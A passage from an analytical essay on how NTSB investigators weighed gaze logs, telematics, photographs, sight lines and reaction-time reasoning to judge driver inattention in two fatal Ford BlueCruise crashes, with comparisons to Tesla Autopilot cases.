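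The NTSB could not establish that she was driving when she made the 3:07 call. The car was already on but might have been parked, so the call is not evidence of how she behaved at the wheel.

The driver's call records show no sign that she was using her phone, but the agency pointed out that they would not include scrolling through social media or typing in a messaging app. It based its finding that she was probably using the phone on her failure to react and a photograph of an object in her hand. At Mountain View, by contrast, the evidence included a log of the game but no picture of the driver holding anything.

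Data from the phone might have settled the matter, but the state police were unable to download it and the NTSB never obtained the phone. A record of a lit screen with a video app in the foreground at 3:16 would have made the "likely" finding nearly certain, while evidence that the screen had been dark since 3:07 would have seriously weakened it.

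## Gaze data from driver-monitoring cameras

Phone records contained little information about either Ford driver's last few seconds, but both cars had logged where the driver's eyes were pointed. After the Tempe crash, people worked out the operator's glances from video. The Fords' software did this during the drive and also rated the driver as attentive or distracted. It rated both drivers attentive until impact, but the San Antonio log contradicts that rating, and a photograph from the driver-monitoring camera casts serious doubt on it in the Philadelphia crash.

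### From a camera image to a gaze zone

Ford's camera sits on top of the steering column and faces the driver. Systems of this kind generally light the face with infrared lamps, which the driver can't see, so they also work at night. Software finds the position and angle of the head, locates the pupils, and calculates the driver's line of sight. It then compares this line with a stored plan of the cabin and picks the zone where the line ends.

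The gaze zones in Ford's system include the windshield, the center screen, the instruments, the front side windows and the footwells. According to the NTSB, the system treats drivers as attentive only when they look at the windshield. It therefore classifies a driver checking the next lane through a side window as looking away, although few such checks last long enough to cause an alert.

The calculated line is never exact. The NTSB gives 4.1 degrees as the largest error in Ford's system, and the size of the miss grows with the distance to whatever the driver is looking at:

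miss = distance × tan(4.1°)

In the agency's tests, the lower edge of the windshield was 36 inches from the driver's eyes, and the system's estimate of where the driver was looking could be off by 2.6 inches there. On the road 300 feet ahead, it could be off by about 21 feet, nearly the width of two lanes. So the system can distinguish a look at the windshield from a look at the center screen fairly reliably, but it could not establish which of two cars ahead the driver was looking at.

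The plan of the cabin presumably contains only the car's parts, so if a driver holds something up between his eyes and the windshield, his gaze line would pass through the object and still end in the windshield zone.

### The five-second timer

The car gives its first alert when the driver has looked away from the windshield for five seconds without looking back. If the driver is looking at the instruments, the alert is only a message on the instrument panel, and a chime follows three seconds later if he still has not looked up. If he is looking anywhere else, the message and chime come together. The NTSB calls the combination of message and chime a bi-modal alert. A bi-modal alert in the records means that the driver had looked away for at least five seconds, or at least eight if he was looking at the instruments.

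If the driver still doesn't look up, the car gives a continuous sound and a tactile alert, then brakes. It slows to about 6 mph if it detects the lane lines and there is no vehicle ahead, and it stops completely if it can't detect the lines.

A single forward look of 0.2 seconds resets the timer, unless an alert comes while the driver is looking at a distant part of the cabin, such as the floor. In that case, the driver has to look forward for longer. Ford told investigators that this is not typical.

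The short reset leaves a large loophole. A driver could look at a screen for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely:

share of time looking away = 4.8 / (4.8 + 0.2) = 96%

A driver who glanced toward the windshield about every five seconds would never receive an alert, even if he watched the road for only 2.4 seconds of each minute. A gaze record without alerts therefore establishes only that the driver looked toward the windshield at least that often. Tesla's steering-torque timer had the same weakness, since a brief touch reset it.

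Ford's monitoring system does not try to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford has a separate drowsiness feature, but it measures variations in steering, so it works only when the driver is steering. A sleepy or drunk driver using BlueCruise will pass the check if their eyes are open and pointed at the windshield.

### What the cars saved

The module that runs the monitoring system saves data only while BlueCruise is on, and only when triggered by the airbag module, hard braking by the driver, or automatic emergency braking. It then keeps five readings a second from the five seconds before the event and the one second after it. Each reading includes the gaze zone. The module also stores whether the system rated the driver attentive or distracted, with a confidence level on a five-point scale. The only image from the camera is a photograph taken two seconds before impact.

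To read the data, Ford needed help from the system's supplier and a tool that is not on sale.

Both cars were also in a telematics program that Ford runs on a limited number of randomly selected vehicles. Vehicles in the program send a short record when something changes in the monitoring system, such as when an alert starts. The record gives the time to the second, the speed, whether the driver's eyes were on the road, and whether an alert was active. It does not include the gaze zone, so "off-road" could mean the center screen, the driver's lap or a side window.

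| Record | Period covered | Evidence about gaze | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring module | 5 seconds before impact and 1 second after | Gaze zone, rating and confidence | Anything earlier |
| Photograph | One moment, 2 seconds before impact | Face, posture and objects in the frame | Hands and objects outside the frame |
| Telematics, San Antonio | About 25 minutes to 6 seconds before impact | Alerts, eyes on or off the road | Gaze zone, and most changes of gaze |
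| Telematics, Philadelphia | About 16 minutes to 23 seconds before impact | Alerts, eyes on or off the road | Gaze zone, and most changes of gaze |

A gap between telematics records is not evidence that the driver's gaze was steady. In the San Antonio crash, the monitoring module logged five changes of gaze in the last five seconds, but the telematics records include none of them. Either an ordinary glance does not trigger a telematics record, or the car did not transmit the last records.

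In Philadelphia, the module that runs BlueCruise also stored the driver's gaze zone for the last two seconds, and its record matches the monitoring module's. Both modules stored the output of the same camera system, so the match is not independent confirmation.

### San Antonio: the last five seconds

The NTSB lists six looks by the driver in the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash. The Ford was traveling at 74.7 mph, or about 110 feet a second, so the start time of each look gives the Ford's approximate distance from the stationary Honda at that moment.

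| Seconds before impact | Gaze zone | Duration | Distance from the Honda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Center screen | 1.4 s | 550 ft |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Windshield | 0.4 s | 390 ft |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Center screen | 1.6 s | 350 ft |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Windshield | 0.4 s | 175 ft |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Center screen | 1.0 s | 130 ft |
| 0.2 to 0 | Windshield | 0.2 s | 20 ft |

The driver looked at the screen for 4.0 of the 5 seconds. The first look may have been longer than 1.4 seconds, because he could already have been looking at the screen when the stored data began.

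The durations are approximate because there is only one reading every 0.2 seconds. A look that appears in two consecutive readings could have lasted anywhere from just over 0.2 to just under 0.6 seconds. These errors partly cancel over several looks, and none is large enough to change the overall pattern.

The report is inconsistent about the total time he looked forward. Its factual section gives a total of "a maximum of 0.4 seconds" for his three forward glances, while its analysis gives about 1 second. The second figure must be right, because the six looks add up to five seconds only with that figure. According to the analysis, no single forward glance lasted longer than 0.4 seconds, so the factual section probably gives the longest glance as the total.

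During this period, the software rated the driver attentive with medium to high confidence and gave no alerts. This was correct under its own rule, because his longest look at the screen lasted 1.6 seconds, less than a third of the time needed to trigger an alert, and each forward glance reset the timer. All three looks at the screen were also shorter than the two-second maximum NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for in-car electronics. Only the overall pattern of his glances shows that he was barely watching the road.

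He may have looked straight at the Honda without recognizing it as a hazard. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues (2019) in which people could detect road hazards from less than half a second of video, but half of the clips contained a hazard. In a study by Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022), where only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, people missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. A nearly empty highway at night is much more like the second experiment. The Honda may also have been harder to recognize than the hazards in the videos, because a stopped car several hundred feet away looks much like a moving one.

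Even if the San Antonio driver had recognized the hazard, he left himself little time to respond, because both times he looked up, he looked back at the screen after 0.4 seconds. The agency also cites a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens (2007), in which drivers who had looked at an in-car display for less than 1.1 seconds took an average of 1.5 seconds to respond to a hazard that appeared after they looked up. After looks of more than 1.6 seconds, they took 2 seconds and crashed more often.

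### The last thirty seconds

The telematics data extend the record backward. They contain two bi-modal alerts for looking away from the road, one 29 seconds before the crash and the other 8 seconds before it. From these, the NTSB calculated that the driver had looked away for "14–20 seconds in the last 30 seconds":

(5 to 8) + (5 to 8) + 4 = 14 to 20 seconds

This counts five to eight seconds for each alert and four seconds for the final looks at the screen. But an alert comes at the end of the period that triggers it. To receive one 29 seconds before the crash, the driver must have looked away at least 34 seconds before it, or 37 if he was looking at the instruments. Only the last second of that period falls within the 30-second window. A recount from the agency's own figures, which does not appear in its report, gives:

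1 + (5 to 8) + 4 = 10 to 13 seconds

The original total would be right for a window of 34 to 37 seconds. The lower end of each range is more likely, because the eight-second figure applies only if the driver was looking at the instruments. He was looking at the center screen in the last five seconds, and if he was also looking there earlier, both alerts would have come after five seconds.

The recount gives a minimum for the time the San Antonio driver spent looking away, because he may not have looked up at the instant of each alert. The final telematics record came six seconds before the crash and two seconds after the second alert, and it may mark when his eyes returned to the road. In the Philadelphia data, the last record came three seconds after an alert and does show the driver's eyes back on the road. If the San Antonio driver kept looking away for the two seconds after the second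 alert, his total would rise to between 12 and 15 seconds.

The correction hardly weakens the case against him. Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating program, expects a monitoring system to recognize repeated short glances as distraction once the driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds in thirty, and he reached that level even on the lowest count.

The alerts also show that the driver kept looking away after the car had prompted him to stop. Neither alert went beyond the first bi-modal stage, and no alert was active in the last five seconds, so he must have looked up after each one. Jalopnik's *Drivers Behind The Wheel Of Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes* is therefore not quite right to say that he "clearly ignored" them. He did what the system required, much as the Williston driver touched the wheel after each chime, and then went back to the screen.

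### The driver's account

The driver gave two accounts of the crash. At the scene, he told police he was following directions to a charging station with BlueCruise on. He believed a vehicle had stopped in the center lane, but he had not seen it properly: "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He spoke to Ford about two weeks later. According to notes that Ford's staff took and shared with the NTSB, he said he had definitely been paying attention to the road, might have glanced at the center screen, and did not recall any alerts. He later declined, through his attorney, to speak to the NTSB.

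The driver's description of the "black thing" fits the gaze log fairly well. In the last 0.2 seconds he was looking forward, and the Honda was about 20 feet away. He might instead have been describing one of the two earlier glimpses.

The log is hard to reconcile with his statement about paying attention. He spent four times as long looking at the screen as at the road, much more than "might have glanced" suggests. He did look at the road three times in five seconds, and a driver who keeps looking up may sincerely feel that he is watching it. The telematics data also show two alerts in the last half minute, so he was wrong about them or had forgotten them.

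The NTSB's factual section records his admission that he "might have glanced" at the screen, while its analysis says that he reported "frequently glancing" at it. His interviews may contain more than the factual section repeats. The gaze log establishes that he glanced at the screen frequently, so the finding of distraction does not depend on which version is right.

Jalopnik also mentions speculation, which it attributes to TechCrunch, that the driver was falling asleep. The speculation seems to come from the photograph, which shows him sitting upright and wearing glasses, with his head on or near the headrest and turned slightly to the right. His left eye appears closed and his right eye partly open.

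The log recorded the driver looking at the center screen two seconds before impact, when the camera took this photograph. Looking down at a screen lowers a driver's eyelids, and in an American car the center screen is to the driver's right. He might also have been blinking. A single photograph isn't enough to distinguish these explanations from drowsiness, but the log shows that his gaze switched between the screen and the windshield five times in five seconds, which would be unusual for someone falling asleep. The NTSB found no evidence that he was fatigued.

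### Philadelphia: eyes forward

In the Philadelphia log, all the readings in the last five seconds placed the driver's gaze on the windshield, and the software rated her attentive with high confidence.

The earlier telematics data are less favorable to the driver. She switched on hands-free mode 86 seconds before the crash, and exactly a minute later the car gave her a bi-modal alert for looking away. The last record before the crash shows her eyes back on the road within three seconds of the alert.

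The system also recorded "eyes off-road" three times over about seven seconds just before she switched BlueCruise on, while she was driving at 77 mph. These records do not establish that she was driving without looking at the road, because they do not show where her eyes were between those moments. The system is meant to monitor the driver when BlueCruise is running, so the value recorded before then might be a default. The NTSB did not rely on it.

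The photograph is the most important evidence from her car. It shows her sitting upright, facing forward, with both eyes open. At the top of the image, her left hand holds a dark object with a straight lower edge and curved corners, and her thumb is around the side facing her. Her right wrist is close to it. The rest of the object is outside the frame.

Each successive description of the object in the image is more definite. The factual section of the NTSB report calls it "a barely visible dark object", while the analysis describes a partially visible rectangular object resembling a cell phone. Fortune (2026) called it a cellphone and wrote that the driver, who had it propped above the wheel, "appeared focused" on it. The object probably was a phone, since few other things of that shape are likely to be in a driver's hand at three in the morning. But the photograph does not show the screen,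 and it cannot show whether she was looking at the phone or over the top of it.

### The November 2024 re-enactment

On November 21, 2024, investigators tested whether a driver could look at a phone in that position while the system logged her gaze as forward. They put a volunteer driver in another 2022 Mach-E at a Ford facility in Dearborn, Michigan. Ford made the monitoring system behave as if BlueCruise were on, so the car could stay parked, and connected a display that showed the live camera image and the gaze zone.

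The investigators first adjusted the steering column until the camera's view matched the crash photograph. Then they positioned the volunteer's face, shoulders, forearms and fingers to match the driver's. He held a phone 6 inches long and 3 inches wide so that only its lower end appeared in the image, as the object had on the night of the crash. To do this he had to sit very close to the wheel with his forearms pressed against it.

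The volunteer looked at each target with the phone upright, with the phone sideways, and with no phone. When there was no phone, a marker on top of the steering wheel took its place. Two of the targets were stickers just inside the lower edge of the windshield zone, and two were just below it. The investigators placed these four about 2.6 to 3 inches from the boundary, far enough that the 4.1-degree error should not push a reading across it. When the volunteer said "done", the investigators noted the zone.

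| What he looked at | No phone | Phone sideways | Phone upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the steering wheel, or the phone held there | Instruments | Windshield | Windshield |
| Windshield, just above its lower edge, both sides | Windshield | Windshield | Windshield |
| Just below the windshield, right side | Instruments | Instruments | Instruments |
| Just below the windshield, left side | Instruments | Alternated between instruments and windshield | Instruments |

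The system classified his gaze as on the windshield when he looked directly at the phone, whichever way he held it. It classified nearly all the other targets correctly, so it was not returning the same result every time. The one unstable reading came when he had to move his head far to see around the sideways phone.

The system probably treated the phone and the top of the wheel differently because the phone was higher. If the phone was 15 inches from his eyes and he looked at a point 3 inches above the rim, his gaze would have been about 11 degrees higher than when he looked at the rim. That is far more than the possible tracking error and enough for his line of sight to clear the dashboard and reach the windshield. On this explanation, the system measured the direction of his eyes correctly but misclassified his gaze because the phone and the road were in the same direction.

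One volunteer is enough to prove that this mistake can happen. If the height explanation is right, the mistake depends on where the phone is rather than on anything peculiar to him. He was three inches taller than the crash driver, but this probably makes little difference. A shorter person in the same seat would look down at the phone less steeply, and her line of sight would meet the windshield higher up. Ford helped run the test and had no obvious reason to want this result.

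But a test with one person cannot show how often the mistake happens among drivers of different builds, with different phones and seating positions. The volunteer was parked and held his gaze still on request, whereas a driver using a phone on the highway would probably look up now and then. The test also cannot show that the Philadelphia driver was looking at her phone. In its formal finding, the NTSB said only that the system "would have permitted" her to use the phone in a distracting way without an alert.

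If the driver-monitoring system gives the same reading for a driver watching the road and a driver watching a phone at the top of the wheel, the reading cannot help an investigator choose between them, because the likelihood ratio is about 1. The gaze log still makes other possibilities unlikely, such as that the driver was looking at the center screen or at a phone in her lap.

The camera evidence cannot distinguish between at least three possible explanations: she was reading the phone, looking over it at the road, or staring ahead without taking much in. Her drinking makes the third more plausible. The finding of disengagement therefore has to be based on her failure to react.

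The evidence that she was holding a phone is much stronger than the evidence that she was trying to deceive the camera. The agency nonetheless referred to "the manner in which she likely used her phone to avoid receiving distraction alerts", and treated this as a sign of overreliance on the car. The order of events fits that account, because the alert came 26 seconds before the crash and her eyes were on the windshield at the end. But people also hold phones at the top of the wheel in cars with no monitoring, since it lets them see the phone and the road together. Nobody knows how well she understood Ford's system, or where the phone was when the alert sounded.

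### Testing the rating "attentive"

In a document from its BlueCruise investigation, NHTSA says the cars use a camera-based system "to determine driver attentiveness to the roadway". The system estimates which zone the driver is looking at, with some error, and applies a rule to the result, so an investigator should take "attentive" to mean only that the driver met the rule.

The rating failed for different reasons in the two crashes. In San Antonio, the gaze zones were probably right, but the rule let a driver pass who was looking at a screen 80% of the time. In Philadelphia, the system classified the driver's gaze as on the windshield throughout, so a stricter rule would have made no difference. An investigator can find the first problem by adding up the glance times, but needs a picture or a test of the equipment to find the second.

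The confidence level is of little help in judging engagement because it expresses how sure the software was of its own classification, not the probability that the driver was paying attention. The Philadelphia driver was probably easy to classify because she was upright, with her eyes open and pointing steadily in one direction. The San Antonio driver wore glasses and kept moving his eyes, which may be why the confidence was sometimes lower in his case.

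A rating of "distracted" needs checking too, because a driver could set off an alert by looking out the side window at a vehicle beside him for more than five seconds. That must be fairly rare, since five seconds is a long time to look sideways at highway speed. An alert is therefore stronger evidence that a driver was distracted than the lack of an alert is that he was paying attention.

Ford told CNN, in a statement carried by KVIA, that the NTSB had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The data support this for the cameras, because nothing suggests that either one malfunctioned. But equipment working as designed can still rate an inattentive driver as attentive. The NTSB concluded that Ford's design, which let brief glances reset the timer, did not deal effectively with visual distraction.

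If the cars had stored only the ratings, both drivers would have had a computer record in their favor, and little in the cameras' data would have contradicted it. The separate readings let investigators apply their own rule. For example, they can check the San Antonio log to see whether the driver looked at the road for at least half of the five seconds it covers, and find that he did not. Nobody can check the full thirty seconds this way, because the module kept only the last five and the telematics data cover only part of the rest.

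In Philadelphia, the Ford's forward-facing camera saved a picture every second, starting two seconds before the crash, but its cabin camera saved only one. Five or six pictures of the driver, taken a second apart, might have shown whether she held the object throughout and whether her eyes ever moved between it and the road.

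## Inferring inattention from a missing reaction

The camera evidence was inconclusive, so the finding that the Philadelphia driver had disengaged rests mainly on her failure to react. The Ford's recorders registered no braking or evasive steering before the car hit the stopped Hyundai. The NTSB had reasoned the same way about the crashes in Williston, Culver City and Delray Beach, judging the drivers disengaged because they did not respond to obvious hazards when an attentive person would have had time to react.

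The argument compares two times. Call t the time for which the driver could see the hazard before impact, and r the time an attentive driver needs to notice it, recognize it as a hazard and begin to brake or steer. An attentive driver's reaction should then start this long before impact:

expected reaction = t − r

In a hypothetical case, if the hazard was in view for six seconds before the crash and an attentive driver needs two seconds to react, the driver should brake four seconds before the crash. If the record shows no reaction, the driver was probably not paying attention.

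The calculation concerns when a driver starts to react, whether or not he could have stopped in time. A driver who brakes too late still leaves a record of braking, so the absence of braking can suggest inattention even in an unavoidable crash.

Each part needs its own evidence. A survey of the road gives the longest possible value of t, but the actual value may be lower because of traffic or darkness. Estimates of r come from experiments on people other than the driver. Investigators also have to know that the recorder was working, and they have to assume that a driver who noticed the hazard would have acted. That assumption is less safe when the car can brake for itself.

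### How long the hazard was in view

In San Antonio, the highway was straight with a slight upward slope, and the NTSB found a clear line of sight to the stationary Honda for 1,300 feet. The Ford's speed of 74.7 mph is 109.6 feet a second:

t = 1,300 / 109.6 = 11.9 seconds

The Philadelphia driver had much less time, because the road curved to the right over a low crest. The NTSB calculated a sight line of at least 524 feet, which takes 5 seconds to cover at 71 mph. At the work zone's 45 mph limit, the driver would have had 7.9 seconds.

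The NTSB's analysis of the Philadelphia crash is more careful than its formal finding. In the analysis, the agency wrote that an attentive driver traveling at the posted limit would likely have had time to detect the hazard and start to avoid it. In the finding, it listed speeding among the causes but wrote that the driver had "adequate opportunity" without the condition about speed. She was driving at 71 mph, so her attention should be judged on the time she had at that speed, which was five seconds at most. She may have failed to react partly because her speed left her little time.

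The hazard at Williston was moving, which makes t harder to define. The NTSB calculated from the road's profile that the Tesla driver and the truck driver could see each other from 1,132 feet, giving them up to 10.4 seconds. NHTSA (2018) measured the view at the site with similar vehicles. From the Tesla driver's eye height, the top of the truck came into view at 1,417 feet and the whole truck at 961 feet, which at 74 mph would be about 13 and 9 seconds before impact. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) gives a lower figure, stating that the truck should have been visible for at least seven seconds.

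But the truck became a hazard only when it began to turn, and a witness saw the Tesla come over the crest before then. The driver therefore had less time to react to the turn than the full sight line suggests. The Tesla also had the right of way, so a driver watching the truck could reasonably have expected it to wait.

The truck was in the Tesla's lane for an even shorter time. The car hit the truck about 45 feet behind its front bumper. At an assumed speed of 10 mph, or 14.7 feet a second, the truck's front would have entered the lane about three seconds before the impact. Before that, an attentive driver would have seen the truck crossing a 60-foot median and the other eastbound lane. Even a driver who expected the truck to yield should have been braking by the time of impact.

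The Delray Beach crash was of the same type. According to the NTSB, the truck slowed at a stop sign but did not stop before crossing the highway. Heavy Duty Trucking reports that video showed it slowing as it crossed, blocking the Tesla's path. The Tesla's driver switched on Autopilot ten seconds before the crash, when the car was traveling at 69 mph about 1,000 feet from the point of impact. His time to react began when the truck pulled out, which may not be when he could first have seen it.

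In the Mountain View crash, the barrier was beside the road and became a hazard only when the car headed for it. The driver's time to react is therefore best measured from when Autosteer began steering left, 5.9 seconds before impact.

| Crash | Time available | What the time is measured from |
|---|---|---|
| Williston | Up to 10.4 s (NTSB), at least 7 s (NHTSA) | The truck coming into view |
| Williston | About 3 s, if the truck was doing 10 mph | The truck entering the Tesla's lane |
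| Culver City | 3 to 4 s | The vehicle ahead moving out of the way |
| Mountain View | 5.9 s | Autosteer starting to steer toward the barrier |
| San Antonio | 11.9 s | The Honda coming into view |
| Philadelphia | 5.0 s at most, 7.9 s at 45 mph | The Hyundai coming into view, with no traffic in between |

### How long an attentive driver needs

In a simulator study by Horrey and Wickens, drivers took 1.5 to 2 seconds on average to respond to hazards, which gives a starting value for r. The hazards left drivers about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision, and those who had looked away for less than 1.1 seconds had no collisions.

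That result probably overstates how well a driver on a dark highway would react. The simulator's drivers were steering for themselves, and its hazards appeared suddenly. A stopped car a quarter of a mile ahead looks like any other car, and the driver has to work out that it is not moving.

In San Antonio, the NTSB thought the main clue would have been looming, the growth of an object's image as the viewer approaches it. For a car of width w at distance d, approached at speed v, the angle it fills grows at approximately this rate:

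rate of growth = w × v / d²

The square of the distance makes this clue very weak at long range. For a car 5.7 feet wide approached at 109.6 feet a second, the rate at 1,300 feet is about 0.0004 radians a second. Suppose the driver notices the growth when it reaches 0.003 radians a second, a threshold that crash analysts often use. The distance is then:

d = √(5.7 × 109.6 / 0.003) = 456 feet

The Ford reached that point about 4.2 seconds before impact. The Honda was in view for nearly 12 seconds, but a driver relying on looming alone might not have been able to tell that it was stationary until the last four. If the response took two seconds, an attentive driver should have started braking about two seconds before the crash. The recorder stored the brake pedal's status five times a second, so that was ample time for it to register the braking.

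Lights on the Honda could have given an earlier warning. The Ford driver and a witness both remembered seeing none, but police video showed one of the Honda's hazard lights flashing after the crash. The NTSB also removed the taillights and found a stretched filament in one bulb. A glowing filament is soft enough to stretch in a crash, so this bulb was lit when the Honda was struck. Investigators could not tell whether it served the brake light or the parking light. A parking light would have made the Honda easier to see but would not have shown that it was stopped.

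The witness was driving a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford in the same lane, and she changed lanes to avoid the same stationary Honda. She said that she moved over faster than usual but did not "jerk" the car. Her account shows that a driver could recognize the hazard in time that night, but not easily, since she described narrowly missing the Honda even though she was controlling her own speed. One driver's success does not establish how often attentive drivers would have failed to avoid it.

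Drivers are more likely to miss a hazard they don't expect. Few people expect a stopped car in the center lane of a highway, and participants in the experiment by Kosovicheva and colleagues missed 57% of rare hazards. But they saw each scene only briefly, so the result fits a driver who glances up for 0.4 seconds, as the San Antonio driver did. It is much weaker evidence about a driver who watches the road continuously, because he keeps getting chances to notice the hazard as it grows more obvious.

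The 57% figure may help explain why the San Antonio driver's three brief looks in the last four seconds were not enough, but an attentive driver would have been watching for longer.

### A vehicle ahead that moves away late

A sight line measured on an empty road overstates how far the driver could see if another vehicle was blocking the view. In a "cut-out", the vehicle ahead changes lanes and suddenly reveals a stopped or slower one. In the Culver City crash, this left the driver three or four seconds before impact. With a reaction time of two seconds, the record should still have shown a second or two of braking.

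The NTSB ruled out a cut-out in San Antonio. The witness estimated that 5 to 15 seconds passed between her lane change and the crash, which she saw in her mirror. The road was straight for another 1,200 feet beyond the Honda, so at 70 mph she could have watched the spot for more than 11 seconds. Even by her shortest estimate, her car had been out of the way for five seconds before the crash.

Inattention is harder to infer in the Philadelphia crash. A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford in the same lane swerved around the stopped cars and then hit the roadside barriers. The Ford's BlueCruise module stored only the last two seconds before impact, and the Genesis was already in the next lane when that recording began. The NTSB therefore could not determine when the Genesis had changed lanes or whether the Ford driver faced a cut-out.

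The stored data do allow a rough minimum. Two seconds before impact, the Ford's sensors placed the Genesis 233 feet ahead, while the stopped Hyundai was 209 feet ahead. The Genesis was therefore about 24 feet beyond the back of the Hyundai. It was doing about 49 mph, or 72 feet a second, so it had drawn level roughly a third of a second earlier. It must have been out of the lane by then or it would have hit the Hyundai:

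minimum clear view = 2.0 + 24 / 72 = 2.3 seconds

The Philadelphia driver therefore had a clear view for between 2.3 and 5 seconds. At the lower end, an attentive driver who needed two seconds to react would have touched the brake only 0.3 seconds before impact, and a slightly slower one would not have reacted before impact. In that case, the missing reaction alone would be poor evidence of inattention.

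The swerve counts against the driver because it was a warning. Someone watching the road would have seen the car in front veer away, and many drivers would reach for the wheel or start to brake before they knew why. A Toyota driver in the center lane also told police that he noticed a stopped sedan with its hazard lights on as he approached, so the hazard was recognizable from at least one other lane. However, his car was not behind the Genesis, and the photographs from the Ford's forward camera are too coarse to confirm which lights were on.

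The NTSB acknowledged that the Genesis had significantly reduced the time available to respond. Its account would have been more accurate if it had added that this makes her lack of response weaker evidence of disengagement, and that the case for disengagement depends more on the phone-like object and the alcohol than the wording suggests.

### Fatigue, illness and alcohol

Fatigue is consistent with a finding of inattention, since a sleeping driver is not attending, but it is an alternative to the explanation that the driver was distracted or trusted the car too much. At Williston, the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue in phone records, work schedules and witness accounts, and toxicology showed no alcohol or other drugs. The weather was clear and the sun was high and behind the car, which ruled out glare. After eliminating these explanations, the agency concluded that the driver was not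 attentive but that it could not determine why, which is the most an investigator can conclude from a missing reaction without other evidence.

Fatigue's role in the Philadelphia crash is less clear. The crash happened at 3:16 a.m., and investigators never interviewed the driver about her sleep. Her phone was idle from about 10 p.m. until 2:24 a.m., which could fit a nap or an evening out. The NTSB did not include fatigue in the probable cause, but it also did not list fatigue among the factors it ruled out.

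Sudden illness often cannot be ruled out after a fatal crash, because an autopsy may find a disease without showing that it affected the driver at the time. The Honda driver killed in San Antonio had coronary artery disease and an enlarged heart, and the NTSB considered whether he had become incapacitated before his car stopped. It found that he was at risk of such an event but found no specific evidence that one had occurred. Both Ford drivers survived and spoke to police at the scene, which makes a serious collapse unlikely in their cases.

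Alcohol is the most important rival in Philadelphia, and the NTSB had to estimate how much the driver had in her blood when she crashed. A hospital sample taken at 6:47 a.m., about three and a half hours later, contained 0.126 grams per deciliter. The hospital had tested serum, the liquid left after blood clots, which holds more alcohol than the same volume of whole blood. The agency divided by 1.2 to convert the result:

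0.126 / 1.2 = 0.105

It then added back the alcohol her body would have eliminated since the crash, assuming a rate between 0.01 and 0.025 an hour:

low estimate: 0.105 + (3.5 × 0.01) = 0.14

high estimate: 0.105 + (3.5 × 0.025) = 0.19

The calculation assumes that she had absorbed all the alcohol by 3:16 a.m. If some was still in her stomach, her level at the time of the crash was lower than calculated. The NTSB considers this assumption often reasonable after social drinking but less certain here, because she had also used cannabis, which may delay absorption. Still, she would have been under the legal standard of 0.08 only if at least 0.06 entered her blood after the crash, which would take a good deal of drinking shortly before she set off.

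The police laboratory's lower result of 0.078 came from a blood sample with no recorded time. At the same elimination rates, her level would have fallen from 0.105 to 0.078 between about 7:50 and 9:30 that morning, so the two results are consistent if police took their sample then.

The laboratory also found 7 nanograms per milliliter of THC, the main psychoactive chemical in cannabis. That level could mean use within several hours in an occasional user, but it can persist in a frequent user long after the effects have worn off. The NTSB therefore said only that cannabis may have worsened her impairment.

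Alcohol matters to this argument because it can lengthen r, the driver's response time. If it slowed her response from two seconds to three, and the Genesis left her with a clear view of the Hyundai for less than three, she could have been looking at the Hyundai and still not have braked. An investigator cannot tell from a blank brake record whether a driver was impaired but trying to watch the road, or sober and no longer trying.

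### Drivers who see the hazard and wait

Inferring inattention from a missing reaction means assuming that a driver who recognizes a hazard will act on it. But a driver whose car usually brakes for slower traffic may see the hazard and wait for the car to brake.

Victor and colleagues, whose work the NTSB cites, had volunteers on a test track supervise a car whose automation worked reliably for half an hour and then failed to respond to an object in its path. Of 76 drivers, 21 hit the object while looking at it, although the researchers had told them about the system's limits. Some of the 21 may have begun to react too late, so the share of watching drivers who did nothing may be lower than 21 in 76. Even so, far too many drivers hit the object while looking at it for an investigator to assume that a driver who did not brake did not see the hazard.

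A driver who is waiting for the car to brake will usually realize at some point that it isn't going to, and will then probably brake or swerve in the last second. Neither Ford recorded such a reaction. The drivers' accounts also fit better with failing to see what was ahead than with waiting for the car to brake. The San Antonio driver said he had seen only "a black thing", and the Philadelphia driver told police that she was unaware of what had happened, though her drinking and the violence of the crash could also explain that.

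The distinction matters little for judging engagement, but it matters for designing a remedy. A camera that makes drivers look up would not help the 21 who were already looking.

Partial automation also removes some evidence that a manually driven car would provide. A driver who becomes uneasy in an ordinary car eases off the accelerator, and the recorder stores the change. Under cruise control, the driver's foot is already off the accelerator and can move over the brake without leaving a trace in the data. A record with no driver input is therefore stronger evidence that the driver did not brake or steer than that the driver had not begun to react.

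### How far a blank record should move an investigator

The strength of the inference depends on how many attentive drivers would also have failed to react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hazard is plainly visible for ten seconds, and that 5% of attentive drivers and 80% of inattentive drivers leave no trace of a reaction (the other 20% of inattentive drivers happen to look up in time). The likelihood ratio is 80 / 5 = 16, which raises the probability of inattention from 50% to 94%.

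Suppose the view lasts only 2.3 seconds, and 60% of attentive drivers and 95% of inattentive ones leave no record of a reaction. The ratio falls to about 1.6, barely above the 1.5 assumed earlier for a missing torque reading, and even odds of inattention become a 61% probability. A missing reaction can therefore be strong evidence of inattention in the San Antonio crash but weak evidence in the Philadelphia crash.

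In many crashes, a missing reaction is weak evidence of inattention because there was little time to react. *Driver in fatal Tesla Autopilot crash had seven seconds to take action* quotes NHTSA as observing in 2017 that comparable crashes usually left the driver and the car less than three seconds to respond. NHTSA regarded the Williston crash as exceptional and called distractions of more than seven seconds "uncommon, but foreseeable".

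By 2024, long lapses of attention looked more common. In the summary of its later Autopilot investigation, NHTSA identified 59 crashes in which the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. An attentive driver should have begun to react in nearly all of them. Together with the finding that most drivers steered in the last second or not at all, these figures are good evidence that such lapses were a recurring problem and not peculiar to one driver in Florida.

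These crashes do not show how common such lapses are. NHTSA could judge visibility only where it had enough video or other data. More importantly, this sample too contains only crashes, so it leaves out drivers who saw the hazard and braked in time. Crashes in which the hazard was visible for a long time will mostly involve drivers who did not react, however attentive Tesla drivers are in general. For the same reason, investigators cannot use the sample to estimate how often an attentive driver in that situation fails to respond, which is the number they most need.

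### What pedals and physical traces add

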